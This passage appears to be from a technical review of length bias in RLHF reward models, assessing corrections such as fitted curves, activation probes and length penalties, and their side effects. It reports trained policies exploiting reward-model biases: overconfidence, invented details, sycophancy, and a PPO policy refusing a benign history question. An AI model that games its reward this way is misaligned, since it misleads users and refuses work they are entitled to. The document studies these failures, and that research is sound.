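| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

The curve helped DeBERTa, the old model with a strong length preference. On AlpacaEval, all four newer models ended with a negative correlation with length, although AllenAI's had already been slightly negative. The correlation was further from zero than before for every newer model except Skywork Llama 8B. On GSM8K, all four ended with a positive correlation that was larger than before.

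Differences between prompts would explain why the sign depends on the dataset. Open-ended requests that call for long answers may also receive higher scores, as in the essay example. Hard math problems tend to get long, wrong answers that score poorly, so a pooled curve would slope downward, and subtracting it would raise the scores of longer answers.

When the AllenAI model picked the best of 64 answers to each math problem, 71.5% of its picks were correct before the length correction and 67.9% after it. For the other four models, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. On AlpacaEval, answers picked with the corrected rewards had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against those picked with the original rewards, so the correction brought little or no benefit.

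Lamparth and colleagues prove that if a correction of this general kind measures how strongly the reward depends on length in a set of answers and subtracts exactly that amount, the measured dependence in that set must become zero. The correction therefore always passes a test on the same answers. The proof does not cover other answers, including those the policy will write after training.

Subtracting each prompt's average length and average reward before fitting the line would avoid the error in the four-answer example, because the fitted slope would then be the true 0.2 per 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues define a version of their measurement that similarly ignores differences between prompts. Using one slope for all prompts would still fail when some questions need detailed answers and others need short ones. If the reward rises with length on half the prompts and falls equally fast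 on the other half, the fitted slope is zero and the correction has no effect.

Corrections built into training carry the same risk when they measure correlation across a batch of mixed prompts, as *ODIN* and Zhao and colleagues do. In *ODIN*'s test pairs, the error left a preference for longer answers in place.

### Long correct answers ranked below wrong ones

Overcorrection can also happen when developers choose training data to make a reward model indifferent to length. *One Bias After Another* included a math test that some newer reward models failed by penalizing length. The test used three answers to each GSM8K problem. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted every problem many times to produce a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The same model, instructed to keep the result the same, then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words.

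DeBERTa ranked the correct answer above the wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. It could not tell right from wrong on these problems, but it reliably chose the much longer text. The AllenAI model showed the opposite pattern, with 81.2% accuracy when correct answers were concise and 56.2% when they were verbose, so it often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The three Skywork models lost between 8 and 14 points.

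The paper links these losses to the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. The model that expanded the answers may also have introduced mistakes, which could explain some of the drop.

The pooled correlation gives the wrong direction for these models' length bias. On RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's rewards had a rank correlation of +0.37 with length. A developer who saw only that figure would conclude that the model favors long answers and might add a length penalty, which would worsen the problem on math answers.

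### Removing a verbosity direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* proposes a repair that works for either kind of error. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a vector of activations h, from which its last layer computes the score. The team averages h over the verbose correct answers, subtracts the average over the concise correct answers, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a *linear probe*, along which the model's activations differ between verbose and concise text. The repair removes that component from every answer's activations:

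$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the last layer simply multiplies h by a fixed set of weights w, the new reward is

$$r' = r - (p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$$

The factor w·p is positive in a model that rewards verbosity and negative in one that penalizes it, so the same formula can lower or raise the scores of verbose answers. Suppose w·p is −0.5 and p·h is 3 units higher for the verbose answer. The model was subtracting 1.5 points from that answer's score for verbosity, and the repair adds them back.

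The probe also avoids the mistake in the four-answer example. Every problem contributes both a verbose and a concise answer, so differences between problems cancel when the team subtracts one average from the other.

The table shows how often each reward model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the repair.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
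|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |

The repair removed most of the gap for the AllenAI model and both Qwen models without lowering their accuracy on concise answers by more than half a point. It had much less effect on Skywork Llama. DeBERTa ended slightly below chance on both versions because all of its apparent skill had come from length.

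The probe also did better than the fitted curve when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, while the curve raised it to 0.12. Length-controlled win rates against answers picked with the original rewards were between 51.5% and 54.4% for four models, but 46.2% for AllenAI's. On GSM8K, the average correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounted for all of that gain, so removing the newer models' small length preference on these answers made no real difference to their accuracy.

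A probe built on one kind of question may not work on another. For the AlpacaEval test, the team didn't reuse the probes from math problems but built new ones from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. On RewardBench 2, the math probes lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. The team considers this no meaningful loss because it is within 5 points, but the benchmark's top five models are themselves only 5 points apart.

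The same repair failed on sycophancy. The team added a suggested answer from the user to each question and built a probe from the difference between replies that agreed with the suggestion and replies that did not. A good repair would make a reward model less likely to favor a user's wrong suggestion without making it less likely to accept a right one. On one set of reasoning tasks, Skywork Qwen 8B switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one 36.5% of the time before the team removed the probe and 16.0% afterward. But the share of its mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On math questions, the AllenAI model became more likely to adopt wrong suggestions, at 88.7% instead of 75.6%, and correct suggestions fixed only 27.6% of its mistakes, down from 96.3%.

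A further test, in which the team trained simple classifiers on the reward models' activations, helps explain the difference. The team measured each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Classifiers separated verbose from concise answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00, which fell to between 0.51 and 0.77 after the team removed one direction. Even before any removal, classifiers separated agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one with an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77. The activations apparently represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing one removes the other.

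However, these two tests are not equivalent. An equivalent test for length would separate useful detail from padding, which is harder than separating long answers from short ones. On grade-school math, a concise solution is complete and extra words add little. In open-ended answers, a verbosity direction might include some of the credit for useful detail. *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure for such answers.

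## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The simplest way to shorten a policy's answers is to keep the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty with PPO, two of their three runs failed to train. Lamparth and colleagues tried one with GRPO in 2026. Their runs did train, and they measured what changed besides length. With a strong penalty, the policy answered more factual questions wrongly and stated slightly more confidence in its answers.

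### The training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The reward model was Skywork Llama 8B, which had only a weak preference for length in the tests of reward-model corrections. For an answer of n tokens, the team changed the reward to

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four runs with different random seeds at each value. Each run made 600 updates on prompts from UltraFeedback, with four answers per prompt, a cap of 256 tokens and a KL coefficient β of 0.02. The batch settings suggest that each update used one prompt, so a run would have covered only about 600 prompts.

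This penalty is large compared with β. At λ = 8, each extra token lowers the reward by 0.08 points. Unless the reward model's score rises to compensate, that multiplies an answer's weight under the optimal policy by e^(−0.08/0.02), or about 0.02. The trained policies shortened their answers by at most 17%, so training probably ended well before reaching the optimum.

### What the team measured

The team measured response length on 50 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. They checked general ability with 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each question required a single-letter answer.

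Another 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. The policy had to give its best answer and the probability that it was correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer matched the reference. These replies gave four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers.
- **Stated confidence** is the average probability that the policy gave.
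- **Expected calibration error** compares the two. The team sorted the answers into ten confidence ranges of equal width and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each range by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.
- **AUROC**, another name for AUC, measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

To measure sycophancy, the team asked each of 500 questions twice and pushed back after the first answer. The regressive flip rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong, and the overall flip rate is the share that changed at all.

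The table gives averages over four runs, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
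| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Regressive flip rate | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |
| Overall flip rate | 0.72 | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |

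Training without the penalty left accuracy, confidence and calibration about where they started, so the penalty caused the damage at λ = 8, not reinforcement learning in general. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

At λ = 8, AUROC also fell, meaning the model's probabilities became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A developer can use a simple formula to lower probabilities that are all too high but in the right order, but this rescaling cannot repair a fall in AUROC.

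The four runs at λ = 8 must have ended with very different accuracies. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error alone would give an interval at most about 0.06 wide, but the reported interval is 0.29 to 0.52. Some of these policies may have lost little accuracy and others a lot.

### Why shorter answers might be more confident

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to a loss of hedging. Expressing doubt takes words, and they cite evidence that models write longer answers when they are uncertain. A policy penalized for each token can reduce the penalty by leaving out its qualifications.

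Reward models don't discourage this. *One Bias After Another* compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated plainly. All five reward models, including the one in the GRPO runs, scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) also found that reward models score the same answer higher when it comes with a higher confidence rating. In the GRPO runs, the length penalty at λ = 8 would have subtracted about 0.7 points for that seven-word hedge, on top of whatever the reward model subtracted.

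In the bell-curve model with independent features and a fixed β, each feature shifts by its own slope divided by β, so a length penalty has no effect on confidence. The penalty changes confidence only if length and confidence vary together. If confident answers tend to be shorter, penalizing length also favors confidence, even when hedging has no effect on the reward model's score. Lamparth and colleagues' description of the change as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence is therefore misleading if taken literally. This reward model does score hedging lower, which would add to the penalty's effect on confidence, but that apparently had little effect alone, since stated confidence did not rise at λ = 0.

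The experiment leaves a gap in this explanation. The team doesn't report how often the policies hedged in ordinary answers. They measured confidence as a number stated in a short reply to a trivia question, whereas the training rewarded full chat answers. Hedging less might also lead the policies to state higher probabilities, but nobody tested this. As a further check, Lamparth and colleagues suggest regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence among the policy's answers to each prompt, controlling for length.

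### Overcorrection as a rival explanation

The penalty may have been too strong. Overcorrection lowers quality even if no other unwanted feature replaces length, and several of the results fit this explanation.

There was little length growth to correct, since answers grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty, from 192 to 204. The 256-token cap may have hidden some growth, but much growth was unlikely with this reward model, whose scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of only 0.13 on AlpacaEval. At that correlation, the bell-curve model predicts that length accounts for less than 2% of the reward gained. The reward model also scored long correct answers to math problems too low. At λ = 8, the penalty shortened answers to 22 tokens below the starting model's average, so it did far more than remove drift.

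The milder penalty roughly cancelled the growth, leaving responses at 188 tokens, and did no clear harm. Accuracy was 0.52, with an interval that includes the starting value of 0.56, and AUROC did not change. Lamparth and colleagues consider λ = 4 an intermediate case in which four runs were too few to detect the damage. That is possible, since the interval also includes a loss of nine points. But the milder penalty did not improve any measure, so it is not evidence that a well-chosen penalty would have helped.

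Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because the policy gave more wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 0.15, which accounts for about four-fifths of the change, while stated confidence rose by only 0.04, from 0.80.

Overcorrection does not easily explain the accuracy loss either. A trivia answer takes only a few words, so a length penalty should give the policy little reason to answer worse. MMLU accuracy held steady, which suggests that the policy had not lost knowledge in general. The loss also can't be explained just by the penalty outweighing the reward model's quality signal. Unpenalized training did not raise TriviaQA accuracy above its starting level, so losing that signal should at worst have left accuracy there.

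In an appendix, Fatemi and colleagues describe a more direct mechanism. They warn that a penalty on each step can teach a model to limit the total penalty by stopping early instead of solving the problem. If the model learned to stop early in general, its trivia answers could be incomplete while its single-letter answers were unaffected.

Refusals and unusable replies could also lower accuracy, and the team did not count them. The team argues that more refusals are unlikely, partly because the judge compared answers with a reference. But a refusal would not match the reference, so it would count as wrong. The published averages may not all cover the same replies. On a single set of answers, the calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At λ = 8 that gap is at least 0.42, even allowing for rounding, while the calibration error is 0.41. One explanation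 is that some replies counted toward accuracy but contained no usable probability.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as bias substitution, because an unwanted feature other than length changed while accuracy fell. The result fits that definition, but this doesn't show that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy. The experiment provides good evidence that a strong penalty causes harm, but only weak evidence of how. Penalizing only the tokens beyond the starting model's usual length would help decide between the two explanations. If answers stayed near 192 tokens and confidence still rose, overcorrection would be a poor explanation. Repeating the experiment with more models would also help, since it used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

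### Refusals that remained under a length penalty

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, report an earlier case where a length penalty was not enough. They ran PPO on several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and used the penalty formula of Singhal and colleagues, with N set to 250 tokens for dialogue. Throughout training, they used GPT-4 to compare each policy with its supervised starting model. Ordinary PPO's win rate fell sharply in the later stages. The length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined toward the end.

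Miao and colleagues explain that length doesn't capture every way of exploiting the reward model, such as excessive caution. When asked how serial killers had escaped capture for so long in the 1970s and 1980s, the supervised model answered, but the policy with the length penalty refused in three sentences and invited the user to ask something else.

The penalty shortened this refusal but did not cause it. Ordinary PPO had refused the same question at much greater length, urging the user to seek counseling and disconnect from the internet. Lamparth and colleagues cite the refusal as a case where pressure affected an untargeted feature, and it looks like drift moving from length to refusals. But no one counted refusals with and without the penalty, so the example shows only that one unwanted behavior persisted when another was corrected.

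The penalty also had benefits. When asked about soil for a cactus, the ordinary PPO policy drifted into advice on moving a succulent outdoors, while the penalized policy gave a short, relevant answer. Miao and colleagues also compared both policies with one trained using their own method, which penalizes changes in the size of the model's final-layer activations. With Llama 3 8B on general instructions, their method beat ordinary PPO in 68% of comparisons and lost in 12%. Against PPO with the length penalty, it won 58% and lost 16%, which suggests that the penalty improved PPO overall.

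### Other things the reward model favors

A correction can send drift elsewhere only if the reward favors some other unwanted feature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) looked for such features in several reward models, including the one from the GRPO runs. Lamparth and colleagues summarize the results. The audit used only the reward model's scores, not its internal activations. It rewrote answers to add one attribute at a time while keeping their length the same, then compared the reward model's preference with that of a strong language model acting as judge.

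The audit tested 17 candidate attributes across five topics. The reward model gave higher scores for ten that the judge marked down, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests judges for 12 kinds of bias, also finds this reward model highly susceptible to several of them, even though the model ranked 83% of the unaltered pairs correctly.

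A bias toward invented details doesn't by itself explain the result at λ = 8. Such a bias could plausibly make a policy less accurate, but the runs without a penalty used the same reward model and lost no accuracy on TriviaQA. The audit did not test expressed confidence, and it cautions that a policy need not learn every bias of its reward model.

Sycophancy is another candidate, because agreeing with someone can take fewer words than explaining why they are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with existing data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They used 14,375 responses from eight language models, all to posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model had already labeled whether each response endorsed what the poster did.

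After adjusting for differences between models and between posts, responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). That is roughly 31 tokens at about four characters per token, so the penalty at λ = 8 would give endorsing the poster a 2.5-point advantage. The models' separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault had no reliable connection with the length of the full response.

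This association may not predict how a policy drifts. The data contain only one response per model and post, whereas GRPO compares answers by the same model to the same post. The direction of the association can also differ. In work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) that Lamparth and colleagues cite, sycophancy went with longer answers, and a policy that learned to exploit a reward model's bias toward one also increased the other. In the GRPO runs, the flip rates had no consistent trend as the penalty rose, although changing an answer under pressure is a different behavior from endorsing someone's conduct.

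### Penalties that shortened answers without lowering accuracy

Length penalties have worked well on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common design that gives a correct answer of n tokens a reward of 1 − γn and a wrong answer zero. With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens earns 0.5, which is still more than a wrong answer of any length, so the penalty favors shorter answers only among correct ones.

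Penalizing the length of wrong answers as well can ruin training. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained models on math with GRPO, giving correct answers a bonus for brevity and wrong answers a penalty for length. Every setting with the penalty eventually collapsed into very short reasoning and lower accuracy, even when the penalty was 30 times weaker than the bonus. One run without the penalty kept an accuracy of 84.4% while using 59% fewer tokens.

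GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which probably explains why such a small penalty was enough. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the penalty makes their rewards differ. Two wrong answers with rewards of −0.002 and −0.008 receive advantages of +1 and −1, as they would with a penalty ten times as large. The policy therefore learns to stop early on hard problems, which need the most work.

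Other methods relax the penalty when accuracy suffers. One is Short-RL, by Yuan and colleagues, which penalizes only correct answers or switches the penalty off when accuracy in a batch drops, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). In *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), Yuan and colleagues report that a penalty that is always on makes reasoning collapse. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusted the penalty's strength continuously during training and cut tokens by more than half at comparable accuracy, while a fixed penalty led to collapse. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) shortened reasoning by 47.3% and raised accuracy by 1.48%, but found that shortening too quickly hurts accuracy.

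A fixed penalty can also succeed if it is small enough and the task is simple. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether a story contains a plot hole. The penalty could not exceed 0.5. Responses fell from 115 tokens to 17, and accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. According to the paper, such a penalty would probably be harder to balance in long-form writing.

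The penalty in the GRPO runs had none of these safeguards. It applied to every answer, it could subtract up to 20 points at the cap, and nothing in the reward checked facts. In open-ended conversation, there is usually no program that can identify the correct answers so that training shortens only those. Wen and colleagues' TikTok system also used a learned reward, but its length penalty was very small, and relevance did not suffer.

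*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports the success closest to ordinary chat. It trained a model to reason before answering questions from many fields. Without a length penalty, the final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which the paper interprets as reward hacking. With the penalty, both grew moderately, and the final answers were shorter than without it. This comparison measured only length, so it would not have detected a change in the model's confidence.

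## When removing the length preference moves drift elsewhere

A length correction can increase drift in another unwanted feature even if the reward for that feature does not change. In the bell-curve model, this happens when the other feature varies with length, or when the correction leaves the policy free to move further in every remaining direction. Lamparth and colleagues derive the first case. The calculations for a fixed KL budget, best-of-n sampling and GRPO go beyond their paper.

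### Features that vary with length

Suppose that several features follow a joint normal distribution under the reference policy. Measure each in standard deviations, and let ρ_ij be the correlation between features i and j. Let g_i be the rise in reward per standard deviation of feature i while the others stay fixed. The optimal policy shifts feature j by

$$d_j=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\rho_{ij}\,g_i$$

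A feature therefore moves because of its own slope and the slopes of the features it varies with. Setting the length slope to zero at the same β changes d_j by −ρ_{j,length} · g_length/β, so d_j stays the same if feature j is independent of length.

The direction of the change in confidence depends on whether confident answers are shorter. Suppose confidence and length have a correlation of −0.3, the slopes are 0.5 for length and 0.1 for confidence, and β = 0.25. The table gives the resulting shifts, measured in standard deviations.

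| Reward | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.88 | −0.20 |
| Length slope set to zero | −0.12 | +0.40 |

Removing the length preference raises confidence by 0.6 standard deviations, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. The original reward favored long answers, which tend to be hedged, and this more than canceled its mild preference for confidence. If confident answers were longer instead, removing the length preference would lower confidence. A length penalty can have a larger effect because it can be stronger than the original preference for length.

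In this example, a correction that aims for zero correlation rather than zero slope would subtract 0.47 per standard deviation of length instead of 0.5, because longer answers lose a little reward through lower confidence. Average length would then stay exactly at the reference policy's, and confidence would rise to +0.36, almost as much as before.

The formula uses the correlation between length and confident tone among answers to the same prompt. Evidence that uncertain models write longer answers suggests that this correlation is negative, but hard questions could produce answers that are all long and hesitant even if the longer answers to any one question sound no less confident.

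### Corrections at a fixed KL budget

Independent features can also move if the policy ends up as far from the reference policy after the correction as before. The earlier example has independent slopes of 0.5 for length, 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 for tone, and a budget of 2 nats.

| Reward | Length | Accuracy | Tone | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 2 nats |
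| Length removed, same β | 0 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1 nat |
| Length removed, same KL divergence | 0 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2 nats |

At the same β, removing the length preference halves the KL divergence without changing accuracy or friendliness. Lowering β to bring the divergence back to its original 2 nats raises both by 41%. The higher accuracy is good, but the responses may now be too friendly.

The size of this effect depends only on r, the within-prompt correlation of reward and length. For a budget of K nats, a feature's drift is √(2K) times its correlation with the reward. Subtracting the effect of length multiplies the reward's standard deviation by √(1 − r²) and leaves its covariance with length-independent features unchanged. Their drift therefore grows by a factor of

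$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

For Singhal and colleagues' reward models, the factor is 1.44 on WebGPT (where r was 0.72), 1.35 on RLCD and 1.20 on Stack.

A developer who trains until the policy reaches a target KL divergence fixes how far it moves from the starting model. Choosing n in best-of-n sampling also fixes this distance, because the divergence depends essentially on n and not on the reward. Picking the best of 64 answers after correcting the reward for length therefore selects more strongly for everything else the reward favors.

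GRPO can have a similar effect. It divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, but the objective in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) does not divide the KL penalty. Dividing only the reward has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation. In the bell-curve model, the optimal policy then has a KL divergence of exactly 1/(2β²) nats whatever the reward, so removing length from the reward leaves the total divergence unchanged, and all of it comes from the other features.

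At β = 0.5, that budget is 2 nats. At β = 0.02, the value in the GRPO length-penalty runs, it is 1,250 nats. That is far more than a real run is likely to reach, so the number of updates sets the limit instead. Even then, at r = 0.72, each update would weight the remaining features 1.44 times as heavily relative to the KL penalty.

*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, describes the same interaction between β and division by the standard deviation. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the advantages relative to the KL penalty. Removing it without compensation lets the penalty dominate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO omits the division. A length correction at fixed β should therefore leave independent features unchanged.

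The factor is much larger for groups in which length explains almost all the differences in reward. At r = 0.99 it is about 7, so GRPO would turn small leftover preferences into full-sized advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a related failure in models trained to recommend items, where the reward depended on the share of people who had named each item. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give one person's vote as much influence as a unanimous choice. In one run without length control, training diverged and the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally with length control. The paper treats the large amplification as a worst case.

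Rescaling probably does not explain the overconfidence in the GRPO length-penalty runs. That reward model's within-prompt correlation with length was only about 0.13, so removing it entirely would strengthen the other preferences by less than 1%. The penalty also did more than remove the length preference. At 0.08 points per token, it would add a spread of 3.2 points to the rewards of answers whose lengths vary by 40 tokens. GRPO would then divide by a larger standard deviation, which weakens the reward model's other preferences, including any preference for confidence. A correlation between confidence and brevity could still be a cause.

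### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards. The classification depends on whether true quality rises or falls and whether the average changes for any unwanted feature other than length.

The rows illustrate the outcomes for a reward with a slope of 1 for length, for a second unwanted feature and for true quality, plus 0.4 times the square of length. In every row, β = 4 and the correction subtracts the length slope. The rows differ only in the correlations under the reference policy.

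| Outcome | Correlation of length with second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.156 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.156 | +0.094 |
| Bias substitution, neutral | 0.5 | 0 | −0.156 | 0 |
| Bias substitution, harmful | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.156 | −0.094 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.156 |
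| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team also fitted reward models to 100,000 simulated comparisons, 50 times for each row, and the results matched the predictions. Removing the length preference improves quality only where longer answers tend to be worse, because rewarding length had been lowering quality there. Where longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length had been improving quality somewhat by accident.

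Oddly, the definitions count any change in the second feature's drift against a correction, even a decrease. In the neutral substitution row, that feature drifts by 0.42 standard deviations before the correction and 0.27 after it, which most developers would consider an improvement. If the correlation were −0.5, its drift would instead rise from 0.11 to 0.27, which fits the name "substitution" better.

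The other oddity is that removing pure padding can count as no effect. In the last row, answers get shorter while quality and the second feature stay the same. True quality in this model does not depend on length, so saving the reader's time does not count as an improvement.

The outcome can also depend on which answers are used to measure the length slope. In another of the team's examples, the reward curves more strongly, with a measured slope of 1.0 on answers of typical length but −1.4 on answers averaging 1.5 standard deviations shorter. A correction based on the short answers would add a reward for length instead of removing one. Even so, that correction is a contaminated success, while the one based on typical answers is a harmful substitution.

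### Why a fixed test set cannot identify the outcome

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every response in the set.

Their proof uses a test set in which length, a second unwanted feature and quality are independent and normally distributed. The reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. Four developers then use the same corrected reward with different reference policies. If ρ_LU is the correlation of length with the unwanted feature and ρ_LQ its correlation with quality, the correction changes the unwanted feature by −ρ_LU/β and quality by −ρ_LQ/β. The four reference policies have these correlations:

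- ρ_LU = 0 and ρ_LQ = −0.5 give success.
- ρ_LU = 0.5 and ρ_LQ = −0.5 give contaminated success.
- ρ_LU = 0.5 and a small positive ρ_LQ give harmful substitution.
- ρ_LU = 0 and ρ_LQ = 0.5 give overcorrection.

The test responses, rewards and correction are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them is also the same. If the sign of ρ_LU were reversed, the unwanted feature would drift more in the two middle cases, and the proof would still hold.

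One developer's model might add evidence when it writes longer answers, while another's might repeat itself. The same length correction could harm the first model and help the second, but a benchmark that never samples from either model would give the corrected reward the same score in both cases. Adding more response pairs or more kinds of bias to the benchmark would not reveal the difference.

The proof does not apply when the test responses come from the reference policy itself and β is known. A developer can then weight each response by e^(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would write. But this works only for small shifts. In the bell-curve model, when the policy is 2 nats from the reference, 1,000 weighted samples are about as precise as 18 ordinary ones, and this loss of precision grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

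A matching positive theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by comparing averages, given responses from the policies trained before and after the correction, a measure of true quality and a list of unwanted features. The proof is short because those averages define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice for showing which measurements are missing. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, for example, scores a trained policy's responses but does not report whether they became more confident or sycophantic.

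The positive result also applies to corrections inside the DPO loss, such as R-DPO, because it requires only the two trained policies. For finite samples, Lamparth and colleagues recommend treating a change as zero if it is within its margin of error.

### How far the theorem goes

The theorem shows that misleading test scores are possible, not that they are common. Other evidence suggests that test scores are informative but unreliable. In an experiment summarized by Lamparth and colleagues, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against them. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But those reward models differed in accuracy, whereas a length correction may change accuracy very little.

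The retests of Huang and colleagues' fitted curve cannot show how often substitution happens either, because the team measured no unwanted features other than length. A clearer precedent comes from image classification, where Zhiheng Li and colleagues found in 2023 that training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue could make it rely more on another.

Developers also have to decide which features to watch. A test that covers length, confidence and sycophancy cannot rule out a shift toward invented quotations. Automated searches for reward model biases can turn up other features to add, but developers then have to measure those features in the policy's responses. Longer lists also bring more false alarms. With ten independent features and a 95% margin of error for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has.

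Some features are also hard to label as unwanted. Confidence is useful when an answer is correct, just as length is useful when it adds information. The classification excludes shifts toward any feature that directly affects true quality, so Lamparth and colleagues accept that their method will miss some substitution. Averages can also hide changes, such as when a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

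Measuring true quality is the hardest requirement. The GRPO length penalty looked harmless on multiple-choice questions, and a judge that shares the reward model's preferences could also miss the harm. But evaluation needs far fewer judgments than training. A sample of 1,000 independent human comparisons gives a win rate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

### What 30 published corrections measured

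Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing bias in preference training, including most of the main length corrections. None reported enough evidence to show success under the review's definition.

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other unwanted features were not adequately tracked | 12 |
| The effect on policy quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

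The team's own retests provide the evidence for two of the five works in the first row: Huang and colleagues' fitted curve and the probe from *One Bias After Another*. The other three are Singhal and colleagues' balanced data, Bu and colleagues' retest of that method, and R-DPO. The team could not tell substitution from overcorrection in any of the five cases.

The evidence against R-DPO is weak. On Reddit summaries at β = 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% without a length penalty to 45% and 44% with R-DPO's two penalty strengths. Park and colleagues called the effect statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. With 256 prompts, the drop is about 2.5 standard errors. But Park and colleagues tested 12 settings with a penalty, and if these were independent, the probability of at least one difference that large by chance would be roughly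 one in seven. GPT-4's preference for longer answers could also have lowered the win rate of the shorter summaries.

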